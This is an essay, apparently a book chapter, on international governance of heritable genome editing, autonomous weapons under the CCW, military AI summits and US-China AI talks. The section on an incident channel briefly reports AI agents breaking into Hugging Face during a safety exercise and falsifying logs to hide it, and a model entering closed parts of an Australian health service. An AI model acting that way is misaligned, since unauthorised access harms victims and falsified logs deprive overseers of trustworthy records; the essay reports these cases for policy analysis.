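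Lander and colleagues proposed a milder moratorium than the word suggests. Nations would voluntarily commit to permit no clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could go ahead if it gave public notice, consulted other countries for about two years, justified the particular use and found broad societal consensus among its own people. The phrase "broad societal consensus" dated from 2015, but Lander and colleagues narrowed it to consensus within one nation. They accepted that consensus did not mean unanimity, and left national authorities to judge it, as governments judge public opinion on other difficult subjects.

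The academies and the Royal Society proposed regulation instead. Their report, *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), said that nobody should attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers could edit embryos reliably and national and international controls were in place. It also said that a country should hold a wide public discussion before deciding whether to permit the practice. It would limit the first uses to serious diseases caused by a single gene, in couples who otherwise had little or no chance of having a healthy child of their own.

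There are few such couples. If each parent carries one faulty copy of the cystic fibrosis gene, on average three in four of their embryos will be free of the disease, and a clinic can test the embryos and implant a healthy one. If one parent has a single copy of the Huntington's disease gene, about half of the embryos will not inherit it. Testing fails to help only in rare cases, such as when both parents have cystic fibrosis and every embryo inherits it.

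Supporters of the path can point out that a moratorium would not have stopped He Jiankui, who ignored an existing ban. Clinics that know what evidence regulators will demand have a reason to collect it, and a country that wants to help these couples has a standard to follow. Without one, the first country to allow the practice would have to invent its own rules. The best counterargument is that detailed criteria shift the question from whether to do something to how, and that He Jiankui had read an earlier set of criteria as permission. Campaigners made the same complaint about the 2023 summit, according to Inf'OGM.

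The case for a moratorium is stronger for now. Waiting denies a small number of couples the chance to have a child genetically related to both of them, while a mistake could harm a child and that child's descendants. Laboratory research can also continue in the meantime. But the two sides are closer than they sounded in 2019. Both ruled out immediate clinical use and left the eventual decision to individual countries, and neither proposed a way to stop a country from deciding badly.

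In May 2025 three bodies representing the makers and users of gene therapies asked for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable genome editing. The International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT, 2025) cited the lack of safety evidence, the small number of uses as other treatments improve, and the absence of ethical agreement. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) proposes stronger legal bans, no academic or financial rewards for unsanctioned work, and limits on access to equipment and materials. These measures target what someone breaking the moratorium would need or hope to gain, but the call has no legal force. The signatories' restraint is more believable because another scandal could damage public trust in treatments that affect only the patient. A company founded to edit embryos doesn't have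 the same interest in protecting that trust.

### The companies

According to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*, news reports in 2025 named three American start-ups that wanted to use embryo editing in pregnancies: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. That June, about 100 people, including investors, scientists and would-be parents, met in Berkeley to discuss genetically modifying embryos. Some hoped for smarter and stronger children as well as healthier ones. In November, the three professional bodies repeated their call. The ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) rejected the claim that "the technology is ready".

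Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes the new company's laboratory in New York, which stores embryos donated by couples with serious inherited diseases. Its scientists take stem cells from the embryos and test which editing tools correct the genetic faults. Tie wants to persuade the world that the benefits outweigh the risks, and says that hundreds of millions of people have such diseases. That number overstates the need for embryo editing, because most of these people's parents could have had a healthy child through embryo testing.

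The science has since improved. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) describes two studies that used base editing on human embryos. This newer method changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. In earlier embryo experiments, cutting both strands sometimes made the cell lose a whole chromosome. Amander Clark, a developmental biologist in Los Angeles who was not involved in the studies, said that six years earlier she had thought editing embryos was a "non-starter". She now thinks treatment might be possible one day. Other obstacles remain, but the safety objection is weaker than it was in 2015, and the opponents who relied on it most will need to explain their other objections.

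### How much the summits achieved

The widest count of national rules, from 2020, covers 106 countries. Françoise Baylis, a bioethicist who had served on the 2015 summit committee, and three colleagues found that 75 of them prohibit heritable editing, five with possible exceptions, and that none explicitly permits it. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, which one of the researchers wrote, criticizes the academies' 2020 report for mentioning the Oviedo Convention only in a footnote. The centre campaigns against heritable editing, but the criticism is fair, because a reader of the report could easily have thought that governments had not yet decided.

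| Policy on heritable editing, 2020 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Prohibited outright | 70 |
| Prohibited, with possible exceptions | 5 |
| Unclear | 3 |
| No relevant policy found | 28 |

Most bans on heritable genome editing predate the summits, so the summits cannot have caused them. The Oviedo Convention alone bound 29 countries. A survey from 2014, the year before the first summit, found bans in 29 of 39 countries, 25 by legislation and four by guidelines. *International regulatory landscape and integration of corrective genome editing* describes an even earlier survey, which found bans in 13 of 14 countries that allowed research on embryonic stem cells. China tightened its law after a scandal, and might have done so without any summit.

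The summits' main achievement was to keep scientists in different countries publicly committed to the same position. When He Jiankui announced his results, almost nobody prominent defended him, and the committee could judge his work by criteria that he claimed to accept. No other birth from an edited embryo has been confirmed since his trial. Technical difficulty and fear of prison and professional disgrace probably explain much of that.

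The count also has limits. Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn (2021) explain in *Response to Levrier* that they classified the texts as written and did not predict how a court might read them. The count does not show whether governments enforce their bans. A company looking for somewhere to operate needs only one willing government, and 28 of the countries surveyed had no relevant policy. The researchers did not cover many other countries.

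### Who may say that society agrees

The consensus condition of 2015 had a practical fault as well as a philosophical one, because nobody was responsible for deciding when society had met it. Academies can judge the safety evidence, but they have no mandate to report what the public thinks, and people may answer opinion polls without much thought. *Anticipatory gaps challenge the public governance of heritable human genome editing* argues that the public should take part because participation gives the policy democratic legitimacy and because experts have incomplete values as well as fallible knowledge. Neither reason shows how a government should combine conflicting views. Some researchers have proposed a global citizens' assembly, which could at least show what a varied group thinks after hearing the evidence.

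Parliaments have the best claim to decide, since they can hear objections and change the law. Britain offers a precedent. After years of expert reviews and public consultation, the House of Commons voted by 382 to 128 in February 2015 to allow mitochondrial donation, which replaces a small, separate set of genes that mothers pass on. Many people still objected, but they knew who had made the decision and could vote against them. A parliament can legislate only for its own country, though, and the 2015 summit committee had noted that the human genome is "shared among all nations". Some people with edited genes will move abroad and have children there. The two years of consultation that Lander and colleagues proposed would at least have let other countries raise objections, though not block the decision.

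The ban in the United States could end without anyone declaring that society agrees to heritable genome editing. It depends on a clause in the annual budget law that stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any trial involving heritable changes to embryos. Congress first added the clause in December 2015 and has kept renewing it. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out of a draft, but the full committee restored it a few weeks later. If Congress let the clause lapse, an application from a company such as Origin would go to the FDA, whose main job is to judge whether treatments are safe and effective.

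## Autonomous weapons: twelve years of talks under the consensus rule

Since 2014 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. They agree that the law of war applies to these weapons but disagree about whether it is enough, partly because they disagree about what is wrong with letting a machine choose whom to kill.

### The moral dispute

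Many opponents object to autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity. Georgia Hinds is a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the Geneva Conventions. In KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026), she calls letting an algorithm determine who lives or dies a moral red line and says better technology cannot fix the problem. On this view, killing is so grave that a person should at least have considered it. A soldier who aims at an enemy can see a human being and may decide to spare him, whereas a machine only compares sensor readings with a profile.

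An artillery shell doesn't consider its victims either, and the gunner often cannot see them. Hinds's side can answer that somebody at least chose where to aim the shell. A machine that kills fewer civilians than soldiers would is a harder case for them. Banning it would mean accepting some extra civilian deaths for the sake of dignity, and the civilians at risk might not agree to that.

A second objection is about accountability. In "Killer Robots" (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody can fight a war justly unless someone can be held responsible for wrongful deaths. Suppose an autonomous weapon attacks refugees, and nobody ordered or foresaw the attack. It seems unfair to blame the programmer or the commander, and punishing the machine would be pointless. Hinds insists that commanders remain responsible whatever weapon they use. But courts usually convict people of war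 crimes only for what they intended or knew, so they might acquit an honest commander whose weapon did something nobody expected. Sparrow's objection is a good argument against unpredictable weapons, but it gives little reason to forbid weapons whose behaviour users understand well.

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines might behave better than soldiers, because a robot without fear for its life can hold its fire until it has identified its target, and it won't kill in revenge. He cited a US military survey from the Iraq war in which fewer than half of the soldiers and Marines agreed that troops should treat civilians with dignity and respect. But Arkin was describing possible future machines, and nobody has published a fair comparison of robots and soldiers under battlefield conditions, where the enemy would try to fool the sensors. Even if machines made fewer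 mistakes per attack, they could kill more civilians in total by making attacks so cheap that armies launched many more.

The American government's position, which is mainly legal, is that the existing law of war already governs autonomous weapons, so states only need to clarify how to apply it. Russia goes further. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, its delegate said Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions, expected autonomous weapons to reduce harm, and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*).

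Existing law forbids weapons that cannot be aimed, but it is less adequate for autonomous weapons that target people. The law protects a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender, but a sensor may not be able to tell him from one who is still fighting. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) says it is hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. It also warns that police forces might acquire them. Relying on general rules would let each government decide whether its own weapons comply, and Austria told the September meeting that it feared a "myriad of national approaches".

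### Banning some weapons and restricting others

Most governments that want new rules would still allow some autonomous weapons, such as the guns that warships already carry to shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react. The usual proposal would therefore prohibit weapons that nobody can use lawfully and restrict the rest.

The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot predict and limit, and those that target people. It would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. These objects stay military over time. An army may lawfully attack a civilian bus while it carries troops, but the bus could be full of schoolchildren by the time an autonomous weapon finds it.

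This approach makes the moral dispute easier to manage. Governments that accept Arkin's argument could keep weapons that attack equipment, for which his argument is most likely to hold. Governments persuaded by the dignity argument would get a ban on the weapons they object to most. The two groups would still have to agree on which weapons the ban covers.

### From principles to a draft

Experts met informally from 2014 to 2016, and the CCW's members then set up a formal expert group open to all of them, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the members endorsed eleven guiding principles, which contain no prohibitions. In them, the members affirmed that the law of war applies in full and that people stay responsible for decisions to use autonomous weapons, because they cannot pass responsibility to a machine.

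At the 2021 review conference, some 40 countries wanted new law. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for preventing negotiations. An American proposal for a voluntary code of conduct won little support. The members gave the expert group ten days in 2022 to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures. In October 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC's president called for a treaty by 2026. The next month the members gave the group three years to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

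The UN General Assembly, which can pass resolutions by majority vote, put pressure on the talks from outside. It passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023. Only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against the second a year later, according to Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*. In the Assembly's disarmament committee, which votes before the full Assembly, 161 states voted for the 2024 resolution and 156 for the 2025 one. An ICRC statement reported by Anews puts the number for October 2026 at 163.

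Support has therefore stayed about the same, but the demands have grown. In 2025 the Assembly asked the CCW to finish its elements "with a view to future negotiation", and in 2026 the committee called on states to negotiate an instrument. An instrument can be non-binding, so the vote does not prove that 163 governments want a treaty. Anews reports a lower count from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaigning groups, which heard more than 95 countries support a treaty at the November conference.

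The number of states ready to negotiate within the CCW grew more clearly. In September 2025 a group of 42 said they were ready, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). By August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70, including 66 of the CCW's 128 members. The talks may have persuaded some of them, and the drones over Ukraine and Sudan may have persuaded others. But the main opponents of a binding treaty were mostly the same in 2026 as in 2021. Geith's *Lowest Common Denominator* (2026) found the same pattern in the texts of the negotiations. Several great powers consistently opposed new rules, and weaker states formed coalitions against those powers. Together these hindered the gradual exchange of concessions usually expected under a consensus rule.

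### The elements of September 2026

The expert group met formally for only 30 days in those three years. Its Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, worked from a single draft that he kept revising, and he thought this moved delegates from political positions to legal and technical questions.

The agreed elements begin by describing the weapons they cover. The expert group's *Rolling text* (2025) had described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. On the last day, in den Bosch explained that only a system's capability counts. The group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a weapon's purpose or main function. A drone selects its target in this sense if officers let it decide which objects within a category to attack, but not if they order it to attack one particular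 formation they have identified.

The other clauses cover prohibitions, the human role, precautions throughout a weapon's lifetime and responsibility. The ICRC had urged delegates to keep what the July draft said on these subjects. The clauses kept the draft's outline but lost much of its detail, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which relays reporting by *The Washington Post* and criticism from Human Rights Watch.

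| Subject | Drafts before the last day | Text agreed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions | No use of weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires | Restrictions remain on systems that cannot comply with the law of war |
| Human role | Human judgement and control, including human review of certain targets found by AI | Control and human judgement remain; the review of targets is gone |
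| Precautions | Weapons must be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | Users must be able to understand the expected effects; the four earlier requirements are gone |
| Wider principles | Ethical considerations; international law in general | No mention of ethics; only the law of war |

The lost review clause already mattered for weapons that people operate. According to the *Post*, the American military used a chatbot made by Anthropic to help identify nearly 1,000 targets on the first day of its war with Iran. An officer who approves a strike on such a target formally makes the decision but may be relying on a machine's judgement.

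American and Russian diplomats, with about ten lawyers each, spent nearly 15 hours on the text that day. The UN switched off the cameras and campaigners had to leave. In den Bosch proposed stopping the clock, an old diplomatic fiction, so the text that the group approved early on Saturday bears Friday's date. Most of these changes look like bargaining. Delegations that wanted any text had only hours left to get one, so those that could live without it could demand changes in return for their agreement. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

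The consensus rule can remove even a duty that nobody openly opposes, as an earlier deletion shows. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chairman explained that some delegations refused the word "shall" in one paragraph because it sounded like a treaty. He said "should" would have made existing legal duties look optional, so he took the paragraph out.

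The group did agree on a description of autonomous weapons, which the American delegation welcomed and said had long eluded the group. Negotiators could use that description in a treaty. The text also commits every member to the view that lawful use requires control and human judgement, though it is uncertain how much this obliges them to do. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the wording on control and human judgement created no new legal standard and did not require constant human control. It also said that the group's work should not lead to a binding treaty.

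### The conference of November 2026

The members met on Monday 16 November for their review conference, where they had to decide what to do with the elements. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate and complete a treaty within a year, and the ICRC also asked for binding rules in that time. The United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. France sought a compromise with some binding and some voluntary provisions, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*.

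Russia used up much of the week on procedure. On the first day it objected to observers, including the European Union and campaigning groups, so the members had to meet informally behind closed doors most of the time. On Thursday it demanded changes to passages of the report unrelated to autonomous weapons. On the last day an Egyptian delegate shouted at the conference president because the talks had shut out non-member states. The delegates also had to leave the main hall because technicians needed it for the opening of the world chess championship. HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus* describes them crammed into a smaller room upstairs, with a crowd around the Russian representative and fifteen others conferring on a staircase.

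Countries reached a deal at about half past four on Saturday morning. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 elaborating an instrument by consensus. It will address how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and how states should carry out that law, along with other possible measures. In 2028 the group will recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol to the CCW. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

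The expert group has therefore gone from elaborating measures in 2022 to elaborating an instrument in 2027. This is slow but real progress, since delegates will now have to write a text in a form that states might adopt. But a single state could still block the text, its legal form or both in 2028, as one could have this time.

Because of the procedural dispute, the conference also never reviewed how members were carrying out existing rules on weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, regretted this, but she called the mandate a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. Thöni was pleased that a divided world could agree on anything. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots was harsher, calling the mandate "watered-down", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree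 to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

### Who stopped a treaty

News reports differ on who was to blame. A Romanian summary of *The Guardian*'s reporting, Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, blames Russia far more than the others. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) also names the United States and Israel.

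| Account | Who stood in the way |
|---|---|
| Antena 3 | Russia led the opposition and stalled; the United States avoided a binding commitment but sought a compromise; Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding text |
| HeadTopics | An unnamed diplomat said one delegation actively opposed negotiations; Brazil's ambassador replied that "nobody's innocent" and suggested others were behind Russia |
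| Yeni Şafak | The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement |
| ABC Color | Mainly Russia, the United States and Israel |

These accounts can nearly all be true, because opposing negotiations is different from opposing a binding treaty. Russia probably prevented the members from opening negotiations that week. A late draft would have started negotiations on a protocol that mostly restated existing law, and according to the diplomat, only one delegation still opposed negotiations of that kind. But the United States did not want binding rules, as its five-year proposal showed. Without Russia's objections, the conference might have agreed to negotiate, but the United States would still have resisted a binding result.

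The consensus rule makes blame hard to assign. A government that opposes a proposal can stay quiet and look reasonable if it expects Russia to object, and outsiders cannot tell whether it would have given way had it been the last to object. The list of governments that preferred a non-binding text oversimplifies at least France's position, because France had said in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate.

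### How the same forum banned blinding lasers

The CCW has banned a new weapon before. In October 1995 its members agreed by consensus on a protocol against lasers built to blind people. Sweden and the ICRC had pressed for a ban since the 1980s. American forces were developing such lasers, and a Chinese company was offering one for sale. The Pentagon resisted a ban until shortly before the conference, when pressure from campaigners and members of Congress led it to give up weapons designed to blind permanently.

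The ban on blinding lasers is a better example of moral argument changing a great power's policy than anything in the talks on autonomous weapons, but it was also an easier case. Blinding soldiers for life horrified people in a way that killing them often does not, and generals had other ways to stop an enemy. The protocol forbids states to use or transfer lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, so armies could keep the lasers that measure distances and guide bombs, even if these sometimes damage eyes. The treaty has no inspectors, but no army is known to have used blinding lasers on a large scale since.

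The expert group of 2026 instead defined autonomous weapons by capability and left purpose out. It had a good reason, because a government can always claim that its weapon is meant for something else. But a definition by capability covers many useful weapons, so governments cannot simply ban everything that fits it and have to argue about each restriction separately. Autonomous weapons also promise advantages that blinding lasers never did, such as letting drones keep fighting when the enemy jams their radio links.

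The members also acted in time in 1995, whereas autonomous weapons may already be in use. A UN panel reported in 2021 that a drone might have attacked people in Libya without a human operator, according to Haber24's *BM Müzakereleri 'Katil Robotlar' Üzerine Müzakereleri Başlatmakta Başarısız Oldu*. Campaigners say that armies have since used autonomous drones in other wars, though not yet widely. Outsiders can seldom check such claims, because the wreckage of a drone that chose its own target looks the same as the wreckage of one that a pilot steered.

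### Treaties made without the major powers

Governments unhappy with the CCW have twice negotiated a stronger treaty outside it. In 1996 its members agreed on limits to landmines that many thought too weak, and Canada invited willing states to negotiate a full ban on antipersonnel mines, which are set off by a person. They finished the treaty within a year, in September 1997. Norway led a similar effort against cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, and states adopted that treaty in 2008. More than 160 states have joined the landmine treaty and more than 110 have joined the cluster munitions treaty, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have joined neither.

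*No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (Anews, 2021) reports diplomats' warnings that a ban by countries that make no autonomous weapons would be of little use. The record on landmines is better than they implied. More than 50 countries had once made antipersonnel mines, and about a dozen still do or reserve the right to. Recorded casualties fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013, though newer wars have raised them again. The United States has barely used these mines since 1991. Campaigners say this is because the treaty made mines shameful even for governments outside it. That is probably part of the explanation, but American forces also had other weapons and seldom had to defend a long front of their own.

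The war in Ukraine tested the treaty much harder. Russia laid huge numbers of mines there, and in November 2024 the United States agreed to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, which was a member of the treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, then left the treaty, with their withdrawals taking effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty. These countries still believed that mines maim children, but they had come to think that they might soon need mines to slow a Russian invasion, and Russia had never promised to give up its own.

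Stigma therefore seems to restrain governments while they can manage without the weapon, but less so when they fear for their survival. In the earlier payoff example's terms, the treaty helped states that were only mildly tempted. This is discouraging for a treaty on autonomous weapons, because the same frontline states may want these even more than mines, since they have fewer soldiers than their neighbour.

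A treaty without the main producers could still do some good. Members would stop buying the banned weapons and could stop their own companies from selling parts for them. The treaty would also give courts and the public a standard for judging governments that had not joined. Autonomous weapons are much easier to obtain than nuclear ones, and criminal gangs may build their own. National laws passed under the treaty would help against these gangs even if Russia never signed.

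A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be the closest to the landmine treaty. The ICRC proposes to forbid weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and the 1997 treaty defines an antipersonnel mine in nearly the same words. In that sense a mine is already a very simple autonomous weapon. Willing states would find it easier to agree on this one rule than to write a treaty on the whole subject.

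The UN General Assembly is one place where states could negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons without consensus. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade, and the Assembly adopted the text by a vote within days. South Africa, which wants negotiations, and South Korea both warned in September against splitting the subject between forums, since the major military powers are all in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). That is a good reason to use the two years that CCW members have just given themselves, but it will be a weaker reason if the states now objecting there are still objecting in 2028.

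### Summits on military AI

Governments have also tried making voluntary promises that cover all military AI, including software that plans operations or suggests targets. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on the responsible use of military AI. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 endorsed a longer plan, but China did not.

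The third took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed its 20 principles. Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine did, but the United States and China declined, even though the principles were not binding. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to fall behind their adversaries.

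The United States had also become more hostile to UN texts on the subject. In 2025 it was one of five states to vote against a General Assembly resolution on military AI, which passed with 167 votes in favour. It opposed another that demanded human control over nuclear command systems, as did Russia, Britain and France, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The American, British and French governments had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so their votes were not simply a rejection of the idea. In Geneva in November 2026 the American delegation would not commit to a treaty, but it mentioned that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week.

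## Talks on AI between the United States and China

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on television that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Companies in these two countries build nearly all of the most capable models, so a promise both governments kept would matter more than a treaty neither had joined. But neither government has published a text of the promise, and the official talks before it were brief.

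### One meeting and one sentence in 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments should discuss AI. On 14 May 2024, staff from the White House and the State Department met in Geneva with a delegation led by the Chinese foreign ministry. The two sides issued no joint statement. According to the United States, its delegates raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. According to China, its delegates protested against American restrictions on the country's AI industry and asked for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing the technology. Neither side wanted to settle the other's complaint, and they did not meet again for such talks while Biden was president.

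In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement in nearly the same words. China had not joined the Western promise of 2022, so only China changed its public position.

The promise was easy to make, because few leaders want to hand such a decision to a machine, whatever their rivals do. The main reason they might is fear that a surprise attack will kill them before they can respond, which led the Soviet Union to build a partly automatic system for ordering retaliation. The Lima sentence also does not cover software that detects an attack and recommends a response. A president with ten minutes to decide may have little else to rely on, and neither country can inspect how the other uses such software.

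### A dialogue with two names

The two governments discussed AI again in September 2026, through different officials. During a round of trade talks, they held what the Chinese commerce ministry called their first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Taiwan's United Daily News reported that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. Later that month Xi visited Washington, where he and Trump agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents.

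*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official announcements, which are almost identical except for what they call the technology. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". Researchers usually reserve the word superintelligence for a system far better than people at almost everything, but Trump uses it as a new name for AI in general. He wrote that Xi seemed to like it. The Chinese foreign ministry responded that it "respects the US side's wording", Mint reported, but continued to use its own.

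The two governments use different terms and have not said publicly whether those terms cover the same events, which could cause trouble in practice. For example, a chatbot that helps a swindler is a case of AI causing harm, but hardly of superintelligence.

The Chinese security scholar Liu Chong argues for agreeing on a shared vocabulary of risk before drawing red lines. This order makes sense for limits on what developers may build. If two governments forbid "loss of control" without agreeing on which behaviour counts, each can sincerely accuse the other of a breach. But defining terms can also take years, as it did in the talks on autonomous weapons. For a warning channel, the governments could start with a list of examples, since they can agree that an attack on a hospital belongs on it without a general theory of AI risk.

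The two governments also described the agenda differently. Bessent expected to discuss testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He had earlier mentioned AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. The Chinese summary of the September agreement listed none of these topics. When asked whether talks between two countries were enough to govern AI worldwide, a Chinese spokesman said the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

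Making the dialogue part of the trade talks has advantages. Bessent and He meet often and can speak for their presidents more fully than the officials in Geneva could. But people who negotiate tariffs are used to giving up one thing to get another, and a dispute over soybeans or minerals could interrupt the talks on AI safety. Few trade negotiators know much about how AI models fail.

### How an incident channel would work

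AI agents are programs that act on their own, often over the internet. In 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. The same year, another OpenAI model entered closed parts of an Australian health statistics service. If an agent broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing could easily mistake the accident for an American attack.

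VOA, a broadcaster funded by the American government, asked specialists in the United States how a channel might prevent this. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that both governments would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents at home, since they cannot pass on a warning they never received. The United States has no federal law of this kind. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report a critical incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. China requires network operators to report serious security incidents within hours, but it did not write those rules for misbehaving AI. Fifteen days is much too slow for a warning meant to prevent a crisis. Even a faster rule would work only if the company noticed the incident, and the agents at Hugging Face falsified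 logs to hide what they were doing.

The governments would then need to decide which incidents to report to each other. Triolo thought an alert was likely whenever an agent gained unauthorised access to a website or other internet resource in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in at Hugging Face would clearly meet Triolo's test but might not meet Chan's. The Australian incident might meet neither, because the victim was in a third country.

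A low threshold would produce many alerts about harmless break-ins, and each alert might show a rival where a system is weak. A high threshold would delay the warning until the hospital had already closed. Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished research accidents from deliberate attacks that use AI, and said that anything affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. The governments could use more than one threshold, so that technical staff handle minor cases and leaders handle only the worst.

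The recipient also has to believe the alert. A government that had attacked on purpose would be glad to call it an accident, so the claim alone is almost no evidence. Suppose Chinese officials think an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. If nine in ten governments would say "accident" in either case, hearing it leaves the odds even. Now suppose the Americans also send instructions that let the Chinese shut the agents out. Doing so would ruin a deliberate attack, so suppose a government would send them after 80 per cent of accidents but only 10 per cent of attacks. The chance that the intrusion was an accident then rises from 50 to about 89 per cent.

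Such instructions are convincing because they reveal sensitive information, which may include how the agents got in, what the model can do, or how the sender monitors its own companies. Triolo thought the channel could stay useful in tense periods but that its survival would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. A first alert could be fairly safe to send if it contained only the target, the time, whether the sender had stopped the agents, and how to block them. The two sides could argue about the model later.

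Washington and Moscow set precedents during the Cold War when they opened a hotline in 1963 and promised in 1971 to notify each other at once of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. Both governments could recognise a nuclear explosion, but an AI incident may be harder to identify. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) summarises an article by Christopher LaRoche in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. LaRoche argues that the United States and China lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one of them could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

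The governments have not said who would staff the channel or what the recipient should do after an alert. Staffing matters because officials may refuse to answer. When American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary. At the September summit the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). That may help, but only if officials take calls during a dispute.

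### What Bessent described in Shenzhen

Bessent gave two versions of the military agreement in the same interview, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and also that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. The first version might require a person to approve every target. Under the second, a general could order an attack by a thousand autonomous drones and let each one choose whom to kill. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the American government has not explained which version it means.

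The Chinese account contains neither version. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and always keep it under human control. He had said much the same about human control at the White House in September, when neither side announced a military agreement on AI. His words could apply as easily to chatbots as to an agreement about weapons.

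Bessent may have described a private conversation accurately, but the agreement appears in no written statement from the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Chinese officials could therefore later deny having promised anything without contradicting any document. The Lima promise was narrower but stronger in form, because both governments published it. As of late November 2026, neither government had explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work or who would monitor it, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

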